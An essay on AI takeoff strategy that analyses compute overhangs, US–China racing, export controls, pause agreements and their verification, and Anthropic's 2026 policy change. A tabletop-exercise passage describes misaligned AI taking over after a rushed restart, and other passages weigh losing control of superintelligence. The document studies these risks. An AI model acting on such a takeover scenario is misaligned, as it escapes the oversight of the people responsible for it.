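Hadshar and Lintz offer a reasonable defense of early release. If one company holds a model back, another will probably release something similar later, so the public will see a larger jump and regulators will have had less time with the weaker models. But this argument is about the models that people can use. The labs' own progress could still get faster, and a takeoff can happen mostly inside a lab.

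A company could still learn from deploying new models, while accelerating AI development less, if it gave them only to a few thousand testers and outside researchers. It would miss the failures that only appear with hundreds of millions of users. It would also earn very little, which is presumably why companies go on to release their models more widely.

### What is left of the argument

One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post argued for hurrying even if nobody knows what controls takeoff speed. In one possible world, the technology makes a fast takeoff inevitable and alignment is very hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies hurry and 1% if they don't. In another, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so hurrying might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% without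 it.

The odds are invented, but the structure is sensible. The conclusion depends on the 50%, which is based on the assumption that hurrying uses up the overhang without adding to it. If compute matters that much, a company that hurries by ordering data centers adds to the overhang that hurrying was supposed to use up, and so makes takeoff faster.

The argument does hold if the alternative is to halt AI research while chip production continues. It also holds, though the gain is modest, if companies reach AGI through better algorithms and something keeps their compute from growing faster as a result. OpenAI wrote in the same 2023 post that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of the compute they use for new models. Such an agreement would provide this limit and pass the self-consistency test, because compute would then grow at a pace that no company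 could change by hurrying. The White House accord contains no such limit. Without one, OpenAI's actual plan of hurrying and buying as much compute as it can removes the scarcity that led it to expect a slow takeoff.

The claim that early AGI makes coordination easier doesn't depend on overhangs. Hadshar and Lintz supported it by noting that there were only a handful of leading labs, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk. They expected more labs to appear if the commercial rewards grew. A company that succeeds by hurrying increases those rewards, so it may have less time than it expected to reach an agreement while there are still few labs.

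## Does racing for a lead buy the time it promises?

OpenAI's argument for hurrying was about how much compute would be available when AGI arrived. Another argument is about which country gets there first. A country well ahead of its rivals could stop before it builds the most dangerous systems, use its lead for safety research, and still finish first, but a country only just ahead would lose first place by stopping.

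Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for an American lead over China in AI, and says the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without proper safety checks and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It argues that a large lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI and a stronger position in safety talks with China.

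The AI Futures Project has a more explicit version, which it calls Plan B. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the group's blog, describes a US government that has no strong agreement with China and builds a lead of at least a year. The government develops the most capable AI it can still control, then uses the lead time to have that AI do alignment research. It also sabotages AI projects that won't cooperate, such as Chinese ones. Marsh considers this plan much worse than an agreement.

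Buying time in this way depends on four forecasts:

1. The rival won't speed up in response to the leader.
2. The lead will survive copying and theft.
3. Takeoff will be slow enough for the leader to recognize the danger and stop.
4. The leader will actually slow down.

Racing can make each of these less likely to come true.

### Why a six-month lead might allow a year's pause

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Anthropic puts the lead at "at least several months", which fits the first figure.

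The second figure is larger because Chinese labs learn from American ones. They train models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, and they use methods that American researchers discovered. While the US keeps advancing, Chinese labs always have something new to copy. After a US halt, they would have less and less left to copy and would have to rely on their own research.

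*Agreements Have a Clock* puts this into an equation. In the simplest version, the follower advances at a speed of a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose China is six months behind, keeps pace with the US, and gets 80% of its progress from copying. If one unit of capability is a month of American progress at the present speed, G is 6, a is 0.2 and δ is about 0.13. If the US then halts, China covers the first half of the gap in just under four months and the second half in just over eight, so it catches up after about a year. If it had kept pace entirely through its own research, it would need only six months.

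Gan inferred the 80% by taking the six months and the year from the AI Futures Project and calculating how much copying would make them compatible. The figure would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. The estimate of a year therefore depends on the group's judgment of how much China relies on American work, and Gan's model can't confirm it.

### What happens if China speeds up too

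The same equation gives a rough idea of what racing would achieve. If both countries hold a steady speed, the gap settles where China's own research and copying together match American progress. The table starts from the example above, changes one or two things at a time, and shows the figures after the gap has settled, which would take roughly two years or more.

| What changes | US lead, in months | Months China needs to catch up after a US halt |
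|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 12 |
| The US doubles its speed | 6.8 | 17 |
| The US doubles its speed and China doubles its own research | 6 | 12 |
| China's own research halves | 6.8 | 17 |
| The rate of copying halves | 12 | 24 |
| The rate of copying halves and China doubles its own research | 9 | 14 |
| The US halves its speed | 4.5 | 7 |
| The US halves its speed and the rate of copying halves | 9 | 14 |

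If the US doubles its speed and China doesn't respond, the US gains about five months in which it could pause. If China speeds up in proportion, the US gains nothing, and both countries approach the dangerous systems twice as fast. The table assumes a steady speed, but real takeoff would accelerate, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than the exact number of months.

China probably has room to respond to an American sprint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and a sprint could change that. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe how this could happen even if both governments only want to protect themselves. Each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more.

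A rival that falls behind may also become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Governments may behave differently, but if they don't, a larger American lead could increase the danger from Chinese AI.

### Copying and theft

A release shows competitors what is possible, even if the developer keeps its methods secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, only four months later.

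Distillation gives rivals more direct help. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An American company could avoid this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would give up revenue.

Theft could erase a lead. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it almost immediately afterward. If the companies slowed down and rushed to improve their security instead, they might reach superhuman AI later but with a longer lead. Until then, Chinese labs would also have weaker models and fewer discoveries to steal.

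The last two rows of the table show how this could work. If the US halves its speed and changes nothing else, the possible pause shrinks from 12 months to 7. If it also halves the rate of copying, the possible pause grows to 14 months. Slowing down doesn't improve security by itself, so the longer pause depends on companies doing the security work in the time they gain.

### Stopping in time

A lead only helps safety if the leader stops early enough. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only about three months to cross at full speed. If a government spent those months debating whether AI had become too dangerous, takeoff could end before it decided. Racing harder would leave it even less time.

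A lead can still reduce risk in a fast takeoff if the leader stops in time. In one of Gan's simulations, the US stops capability research for a year when it reaches the Automated Coder and moves that compute to safety, while China keeps racing. The probability of a catastrophe in either country falls from 80% to 29%. With a 36-month takeoff, the best pause, about a year long, lowers it only from 87% to 49%.

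Slowing down late can increase the total risk. A monthly limit on risk reduces the danger from American AI alone, but it raises the total probability of catastrophe to 97%, because China's AI catches up when both countries have very dangerous systems. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research raises the total to 87%. If the US instead uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout takeoff, the probability is 41%. A leader with no rival has good reason to save its extra time for the end, when it is most valuable, but a leader with a racing rival may do better to use it early.

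The US would also struggle to use the whole year, and a cautious government would probably restart well before it was over. A full-length pause ends just as China catches up, so the US could lose its lead through a small error in estimating Chinese progress. Anthropic says that Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models private, and this secrecy makes such errors more likely. Hidden capabilities are a problem for any arrangement to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms are more tempted to break away when they can build a larger lead before their rivals notice.

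The leading country might never pause. Anthropic's essay contains no promise to slow down once the US is ahead. In its favorable scenario, the lead keeps growing in 2028, and American AI supports the world economy and deters aggression. A country that benefits this much from its lead will find it harder to give up. One company's restraint achieves little while its domestic rivals race, so the government would have to impose a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait for the Automated Coder milestone before pausing might change its mind, or might not agree that the milestone had arrived until AI had passed more dangerous ones.

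### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

Gan gets 29% by assuming that the first country to reach TED-AI also ends the danger from its rival's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If both countries' takeoffs run to completion, the year-long pause lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. If the US shared its safety research and China adopted half of the American progress, the probability after the pause would be 47%. Without this sharing, the plan works only if the US becomes able to stop China's program, and China would have reason to act before then.

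Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the premises for racing count against it. They take the case for racing to require that superintelligence would give the first country a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They accept both premises for the sake of argument and reason as follows:

1. China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival.
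2. The US couldn't hide the project, because it would need enormous data centers.
3. If China could steal the results, it would keep pace, and the US would gain no lead.
4. If China couldn't steal them, it would have a reason to attack before the project was finished.
5. China might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the US would have no time to spare for safety.

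The premises also make it harder to keep control of the AI. An advantage can be decisive only if capability jumps very quickly, since rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene. A jump that fast leaves almost no time to learn to control each new system. Plan B works only if takeoff is slow enough to stop partway, but the kind of victory Katzke and Futerman describe requires a takeoff too fast for rivals to follow.

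Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how a rival might respond. It could start with spying, then secretly tamper with training, launch cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and finally strike data centers with missiles. Burying the data centers would multiply construction time by three to five and cost several hundred billion dollars. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. If they are right, the US can't build the lead, because rivals will disable any project that gets too far ahead.

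Good security would make such a standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if AI projects could resist hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. Security that keeps China from stealing an American model would also leave it with fewer ways to interfere short of war.

The prediction of an attack is the weakest part of the argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to doubt it: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the data centers of a nuclear power is extremely risky. Leaders might accept that risk if they saw that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Katzke and Futerman reasonably reply to the first doubt that a Chinese government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously isn't racing toward it, so the US has less reason to race.

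Their argument applies much more strongly to Plan B, which includes sabotage, than to Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic describes an ongoing contest that doesn't require a single decisive victory, and it wants a lead for setting rules and bargaining as well as for security. But China might not be able to tell a country seeking a comfortable lead from one seeking dominance.

### The case for a lead

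Supporters of a lead can reply that export controls slow China without requiring American labs to go faster. In the table, halving China's own research adds as much time for a pause as doubling American speed, without bringing dangerous systems closer. The controlled technology is also hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson concede that the makers of the most advanced chipmaking machines have kept their lead for decades, because it rests on factories and manufacturing experience. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

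This is a good reply, though export controls will have some effect on American speed. While chips are scarce, those that can't go to China will go to other buyers, many of them American. Chinese labs may also put more effort into efficient algorithms. Anthropic's target is also ambitious. Starting from a six-month lead, halving the rate of copying would bring the lead to about 11 months after two years, just short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants.

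Restrictions help much more if they start early, because the gap takes time to widen. In Gan's full model, the gains are much smaller if the restrictions begin only when the US halts. Cutting the speed of China's own research by a quarter then lengthens the possible pause from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate of copying lengthens it to about 15. The probability of catastrophe falls from 29% to 24% in the first case and to 18% in the second.

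Another reply is that China has no reason to make a deal if it expects to win. A stronger American position could then help, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 points to each country, while racing is worth 3 to the US and 6 to China, so China refuses the agreement. If export controls shift 1.5 points of racing's value from China to the US, racing is worth 4.5 to each, and both prefer the agreement. If the controls shift 3 points, racing is worth 6 to the US, which then refuses.

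A stronger US position therefore helps when China is the reluctant side and can hurt when the US is. Marsh makes this point about export controls and similar policies, and reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary on whether the controls are good. He also warns that racing now and negotiating later would make an agreement harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find the chips that both countries had spent years producing.

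The hardest reply to answer is that some rivals would race whatever the US did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* presents a model in which racing is the only stable outcome when two countries are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe enough. If the gap is larger, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower keeps racing to try to overtake it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses would work, because militaries want the capabilities a pause would forbid.

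Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the US would choose to race. The government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage, outcomes the government considers equally bad. This comparison leaves out the chances that the US loses the race or that the race causes a war. If these together add more than ten percentage points to the risk of racing, the US does better to hold back. Holding back is also better if an agreement would bring the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10%.

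Katzke and Futerman think a country doesn't need to be sure its rival will hold back in order to hold back itself. In their version of the Assurance Game, mutual restraint gives each country 10 points and a race gives each 1, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 11%. If racing alone were worth 9 points, that chance would have to be above 50%. How much trust the US needs therefore depends on how much a country could gain by racing alone, which supporters and opponents of racing disagree about.

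If China's pace doesn't depend on what the US does, racing gains some time, provided the US uses it to pause. Even then, security and export controls are the better place to start. Halving the rate of copying allows a pause of about 24 months, while doubling American speed allows only 17 and means the US reaches the dangerous systems sooner.

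## Can a slowdown make the later takeoff faster?

A government that doesn't want to race can try to slow AI down, ideally together with its rivals. The usual argument for a pause starts from a forecast that assumes a race. It holds that takeoff will last about 18 months and nobody can make it safe in that time, so developers should stop until they know more. But if chips and ideas accumulate during the pause, takeoff will go faster once development resumes.

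Gan's takeoff equation gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose all developers stop capability research at the Automated Coder, keep adding compute for d months, and then restart at full speed. The time T from the restart to TED-AI follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 / 2^(d/12)

| Length of pause | From restart to TED-AI | Net delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
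| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause delays TED-AI by only about five months. The five-year figure probably extrapolates the model too far, because training a large AI system takes time however many chips a company has. But Kokotajlo makes a similar guess in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He imagines that developers are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and, after a deal that lets compute grow, perhaps a month away in 2033.

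### What piles up during a pause

Chips accumulate in this calculation because the pause stops only research. Companies can still serve customers, so they have a reason to keep building data centers. If chip production stopped too, reaching TED-AI after the restart would take at least 18 months, however long the pause had lasted.

A slowdown can create a backlog of algorithmic progress in two ways. Researchers may keep discovering methods that companies aren't allowed to use, which a company could adopt very quickly once the rules lapsed. If the research stops too, the easy discoveries can still be made later, with bigger computers. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes an early version of this second argument. Its model adds up investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each on a logarithmic scale, and assumes takeoff starts when the total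 reaches a fixed threshold. If a pause holds back software while spending grows, AI crosses the threshold with less efficient software and larger computers. More easy software gains are then left to find during takeoff, and the computer that trained the AI can run more copies of it to look for them.

In one run of that model, tripling the early growth of investment roughly doubled the top speed of takeoff, and a pause in software progress should have a similar effect. The author chose several numbers arbitrarily and warned that the post could be wrong in important ways. One reader objected that the model treats the stock of unused investment as constant, when it grows as the world makes more chips.

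A pause's effect on investment depends on how long people expect it to last. Investors pay for data centers partly because they expect stronger models, so a credible ten-year pause might reduce their spending. If everyone expects the pause to collapse, spending could rise as each company stockpiles chips for the restart. Gan's model leaves these reactions out.

Talent probably matters less after the Automated Coder arrives, when the number of automated researchers depends mainly on chips. Human teams still affect how quickly a company can restart. A ban on training would keep these teams together, working on products, while a long shutdown would break them up.

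| Kind of pause | Chips | Algorithms | Money | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute must serve customers | Accumulate | Slow progress; people make models cheaper to run and may stockpile training data | Sales continue | Teams stay together |
| Limit on capability, with research published | Accumulate | Banned methods accumulate in public | Sales grow | Know-how spreads to more companies |
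| No new chips, but research continues | Stop accumulating | Advance, and companies use them right away | Has fewer chips to buy | Teams stay together |
| Shutdown of AI research and use | Accumulate unless the factories stop too | Mostly stop, apart from secret work | Dries up | Teams scatter |

### How long can a mutual pause hold?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan examines a pause between two countries that don't trust each other. The follower is six months behind the leader. Both stop capability research when the leader reaches the Automated Coder but continue safety research. The capability gap never changes, so the agreement looks as stable after two years as on the first day.

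Meanwhile, the follower's compute keeps growing. If the follower secretly restarted its research on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it restarted after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

Gan uses a simple game to work out when this becomes too short. Each country gets 2.5 points if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2, but if inspectors catch it in time, the race resumes and it gets only 1. Let m be the average number of findings inspectors would make per month against a cheater, and w the months they have. Complying is the better choice if

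e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. This is a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, which is enough because a cheater that fails loses all the benefits of the agreement. At that level, however, 68% of attempts would succeed, so a government that wanted near-certainty would need far more inspection.

Inspection also lowers each country's payoff by 27m points, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 points it gains from cooperating. This limits m to 0.056, so inspectors need at least 6.9 months to detect cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

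The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement can hold until at least month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. A two-month delay in responding to cheating reduces the figure to 10.9 months. So does compute that doubles every three months instead of every six. A takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed hardly changes the figure. The fall in catch-up time is more robust because it doesn't depend on the payoffs.

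Gan also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his simulation, a follower that cheats for all three years overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches TED-AI first. If all that matters is who reaches TED-AI first, the follower gains nothing from this cheating.

The dangers in the game are also milder than those in Gan's takeoff simulations. When he uses the simulated risks instead, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than restart a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart the race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

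If both countries comply, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% with a one-year pause, 7% with two years and 2.3% with three. But the baseline agreement can hold for only 18.9 months, so a two-year pause would require cheaper inspection or better terms, such as a verified promise that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader, which extends the agreement to month 25.5. If the follower's takeoff also runs to completion after the leader reaches TED-AI, the probability of catastrophe with a two-year pause is 79% instead of 7%.

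### How Plan A tries to make the buildup reversible

*AI 2040: Plan A* has the same problem on a larger scale. In the scenario, the US and China make their deal in 2029 and halt development for about six months while they set up inspections. They then raise the permitted level of capability together, pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries can trace about 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centers that both sides audit.

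The plan doesn't call for a longer delay, because its supporters expect any deal to break down over time. Astral Codex Ten points out that the New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A secret project using the untraced 1.5% of chips might also reach an intelligence explosion after a little over a decade.

Total research transparency is the plan's main protection against cheating. Companies would publish the logs of their research data centers in real time, so that rivals and outside scientists could spot a dangerous project almost immediately. The inspection devices would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data center, according to 80,000 Hours. In Gan's game, inspection uses up more than half the gain from cooperating even on the first day. The 80,000 Hours estimate is lower, and if it is right, an agreement could last well beyond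 19 months. Neither figure includes the harm a government could suffer from letting a rival see its secrets, which may worry it more than the price of the devices.

Another part of the plan works against this by letting other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly. Gan finds that agreements between equals are harder to sustain, because a country with no lead has less time to respond to cheating. His agreement between equals lasts until month 12.4 if a secret 12-month lead would be decisive, and can't start if a six-month lead would be enough.

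If the deal openly breaks down, Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the data centers the other built after the deal, so a new race would begin with roughly as much compute as there was before it. The chips could require a regular code from the rival country and stop working without it. Or the US could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the other's troops could seize them with less risk of a wider war than missile strikes on home soil would carry. Kokotajlo would use both methods.

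The threat might not be believable. A country that destroys its rival's compute should expect to lose its own, and the economy would depend more on AI every year. Kokotajlo wants these losses to be high, so that governments carry out the threat only to prevent something worse, such as a rival seizing overwhelming power. He concedes that the threat could fail in less clear cases. A new American president might restart full-speed development, citing real progress on alignment, and other governments might decide that the AI is probably safe and leave the data centers alone. If they were wrong, takeoff would proceed with all the compute built since 2029.

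Kokotajlo worries most that regulators following the plan will approve something dangerous by mistake. The threat to destroy compute would not prevent a danger that both governments have missed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for deciding what to allow, though it describes in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's compute. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that transparency and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement even if governments had to decide case by case.

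Destroying chips also leaves the published algorithms intact. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calls the whole buildup "dry tinder" and notes that a defector could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. More companies and countries would also become able to run a dangerously fast takeoff during the 2030s. Even if the threat worked perfectly, the new race would have 2029's compute but better algorithms and more competitors.

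### Limiting the supply of chips instead

Under Davidson's alternative, which reverses the plan, governments would stop or limit the construction of new data centers and let algorithms advance. If the deal then broke down, companies would have no stockpile of compute to switch on and would need years to build one. Governments would also have a good place to apply pressure, since AI depends on large amounts of compute and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the supply chain for it as very specific.

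Kokotajlo considers this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own version for several reasons. People can't undo the discovery of an algorithm the way they can destroy a data center. New kinds of AI design are also more likely to break existing safety methods than larger numbers of familiar models are. Finally, growing compute makes it easier to adopt safer designs. If an AI that reasons in readable English needs ten times as much compute as one with unreadable internal reasoning, a country whose compute is growing can make up the difference within a year or two. With a fixed supply, the safer design would make everything ten times slower, so companies would be tempted to drop it.

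A limit on chips might not prevent a fast takeoff either. In Gan's equation, freezing compute at the Automated Coder milestone lengthens takeoff to only about 32 months, and Forethought found that better software alone might produce far more advanced systems within months. If Forethought is right, a chip limit must be combined with a limit on how companies use AI in research, though a chip limit alone can be mostly sufficient if progress depends mainly on chips.

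The choice therefore depends partly on which safeguard someone trusts. Plan A relies on governments to carry out an extremely expensive threat when the deal fails. The chip limit avoids this because the data centers don't exist, but it gives up much of the economic growth that might persuade countries to stay in the deal.

### Can safety research make up for a faster restart?

People who favor a pause can accept that takeoff will be faster afterward but argue that they will be better prepared for it. Gan's model gives a way to estimate how much preparation they would need. In one example, a country on its own faces a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. If it pauses for a year and learns nothing about safety, the probability rises to about 87%, because the faster takeoff leaves less time to learn during it.

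For the probability to return to 75%, the year has to produce about as much safety knowledge as four and a half months of ordinary research. If learning continues at half its usual rate even when all compute serves customers, as Gan assumes, the probability falls slightly, to about 70%. If companies move their research compute into safety instead, it falls to about 20%. A three-year pause breaks even with only about eight months' worth of ordinary progress.

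These thresholds are low partly because, in the model, each step up in capability carries a certain danger whether developers take it in a month or a day, and speed matters mainly because it leaves less time for safety research. Someone who thinks a sudden jump is dangerous in itself, perhaps because governments and companies couldn't react, should set them higher.

Safety research during a pause may also be less productive than Gan assumes. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade without help, and expects most of the progress to come from large numbers of expert-level AIs. This is a reason to pause at a level where AI can do useful research but people can still control it. The AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises that began with an American-Chinese agreement in principle. In one of them, the players limited the compute used for AI development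 but couldn't see what companies did with it. They set the limit so low that alignment research made little progress, and a few years later a new administration lifted it. Takeoff was then very fast, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two exercises going this way. The players invented these outcomes, so the exercises are weak evidence about probabilities, but they show how chips can accumulate during a pause without much progress on safety.

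### Ending on schedule and ending early

A planned restart can be slower than full speed. After a three-year pause, compute in Gan's model is 64 times as large, so a lab that put 0.8% of it into capability research, instead of the usual 50%, would again take 18 months to reach TED-AI. This requires the agreement to continue after the pause ends. If the agreement collapses, nobody enforces the 0.8% limit, and the same chips can produce a takeoff of less than four months.

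Whether to accept this danger depends on how risky the race would have been anyway. Let D be the risk of catastrophe without a deal, S the risk if the deal runs to its planned end, and C the risk if it collapses, with C the largest of the three. The deal lowers the total risk if the chance of collapse is less than

(D − S) / (C − S)

A pessimist who puts D at 80%, S at 15% and C at 90% should try the deal unless its chance of collapse is above 87%. An optimist who puts D at 10%, S at 5% and C at 50% should reject it if that chance is above 11%. These numbers are invented, but Davidson makes the same point in words. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it much faster can't do much more harm. If scarce compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, a failed deal could create a new danger.

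The same reasoning applies to a complete shutdown of AI development, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Kokotajlo objects mainly that a shutdown probably wouldn't last, and that progress would resume at full speed when it ended. He would favor it more if he became convinced that countries could keep such deals for decades.

To be consistent, a plan for a pause has to forecast takeoff from the restart, with the chips and algorithms that will exist by then, and allow for an early restart. Planners can keep that takeoff slow by limiting chip production during the pause, making new chips easy to disable, or agreeing in advance to limit research afterward. Only limiting chip production still works if the deal collapses and nobody is willing to act. A plan without any of these measures can still reduce risk if people learn enough about safety during the pause, but its supporters should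 expect a faster takeoff than the one they set out to avoid.

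## When is it right to take racing as given?

Most people who read a takeoff forecast can't sign an agreement like Plan A, because only governments could. They still have to decide whether to plan for a race or for something slower, and the answer depends on how much they can influence which one happens.

Taking racing as given is reasonable for people who can't change the chance of a race, if it means treating that chance as fixed. It isn't reasonable for anyone to treat a race as certain while a slowdown is still a real possibility. For example, if a treaty has a 15% chance of happening, a graduate student who can't change that chance still has a 15% chance of living under the treaty.

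Someone who can influence the odds has a simple rule for estimating the effect:

change in expected takeoff length = change in the chance of a slowdown × (length with a slowdown − length in a race)

In the invented case of 18 and 70 months, raising the chance of the longer period by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 52, or about half a month, to the expected length. That half month is an average, and the actual gain is one more chance in a hundred of getting an extra 52 months. The rule assumes that the two lengths stay the same, so a company that slows its own research has to count that effect separately.

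### From one researcher to two governments

A researcher's choice of project, employer and public statements doesn't change how companies divide their compute, so the researcher should treat the odds of a slowdown as fixed when choosing a project. If takeoff is about to start and a slowdown has a 15% chance, a 40-month project has a 15% chance of finishing in time. It would have to be almost seven times as valuable as a 12-month project to be the better choice.

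Speaking in public occasionally has a much larger effect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged within days, though AI company chiefs were calling for a slowdown at about the same time. Common Dreams reported Coxon's view that no company can develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he is right, a researcher can do little from inside a company. But the public ignores most resignations, so few researchers should expect an effect like his.

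A funder can pay for work that changes the odds of a race, such as technology for verifying a treaty. It can also split its money between projects for a race and projects for a slowdown. Diplomacy that makes a slowdown more likely also makes long projects more likely to finish in time, so a funder that already supports long projects has an extra reason to support diplomacy. But it can't make governments negotiate, so it should still expect a race in most cases.

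A single AI company controls its own research budget, security and releases, and it can lobby. It can't control its rivals' budgets.

The American government could bind every leading American company at once, so it has no reason to take the race among them as given. It can't command China, but China's speed partly depends on American speed. In their summary of Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. A government therefore needs a forecast of how China would respond to each policy, not just a single figure for China's speed. The present administration's word isn't enough either, because the next administration may reverse the policy.

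Two governments acting together can end the race, so for them racing is a choice. They would still have to take as given the chips that already exist, the methods researchers already know, and some chance that a secret project escapes inspection. But each delegation arrives at the talks with its own estimate of what the other will do. If both are sure that the other side will race, neither will make a serious offer, and the race will continue as both predicted.

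### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The case for taking racing as given is most persuasive for a single company, and Anthropic made it in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Anthropic still recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

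In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added other reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had moved toward competitiveness and away from safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. RAND, for example, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

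In Gan's model, a near-total halt by one of three labs lengthens takeoff by only about two months, which supports Anthropic's position on speed. But the same halt lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. The model assumes that all three labs are equally careful. If the lab that halts is the most careful one, the halt reduces risk less, and Anthropic's worry about the weakest protections is more justified.

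Anthropic also fears losing influence. Under the invented odds, if a halt lengthens a racing takeoff from 18 months to 20 and the chance of a slowdown stays at 15%, the expected length rises from 25.8 months to 27.5. But if the company loses enough influence to push the chance of a slowdown below 11.6%, the expected length falls below 25.8 months. A halt could also raise that chance by setting an example. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on whether a company has more political influence as a leading competitor or after halting.

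Critics think Anthropic has used its influence badly. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's record $81 billion stock offering, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

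The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair if it refers to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained in public. The signatories don't answer the collective action argument or say what Anthropic should do instead. They might struggle to agree on a proposal, because they include the leaders of several groups campaigning for a pause as well as Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of accelerating AI.

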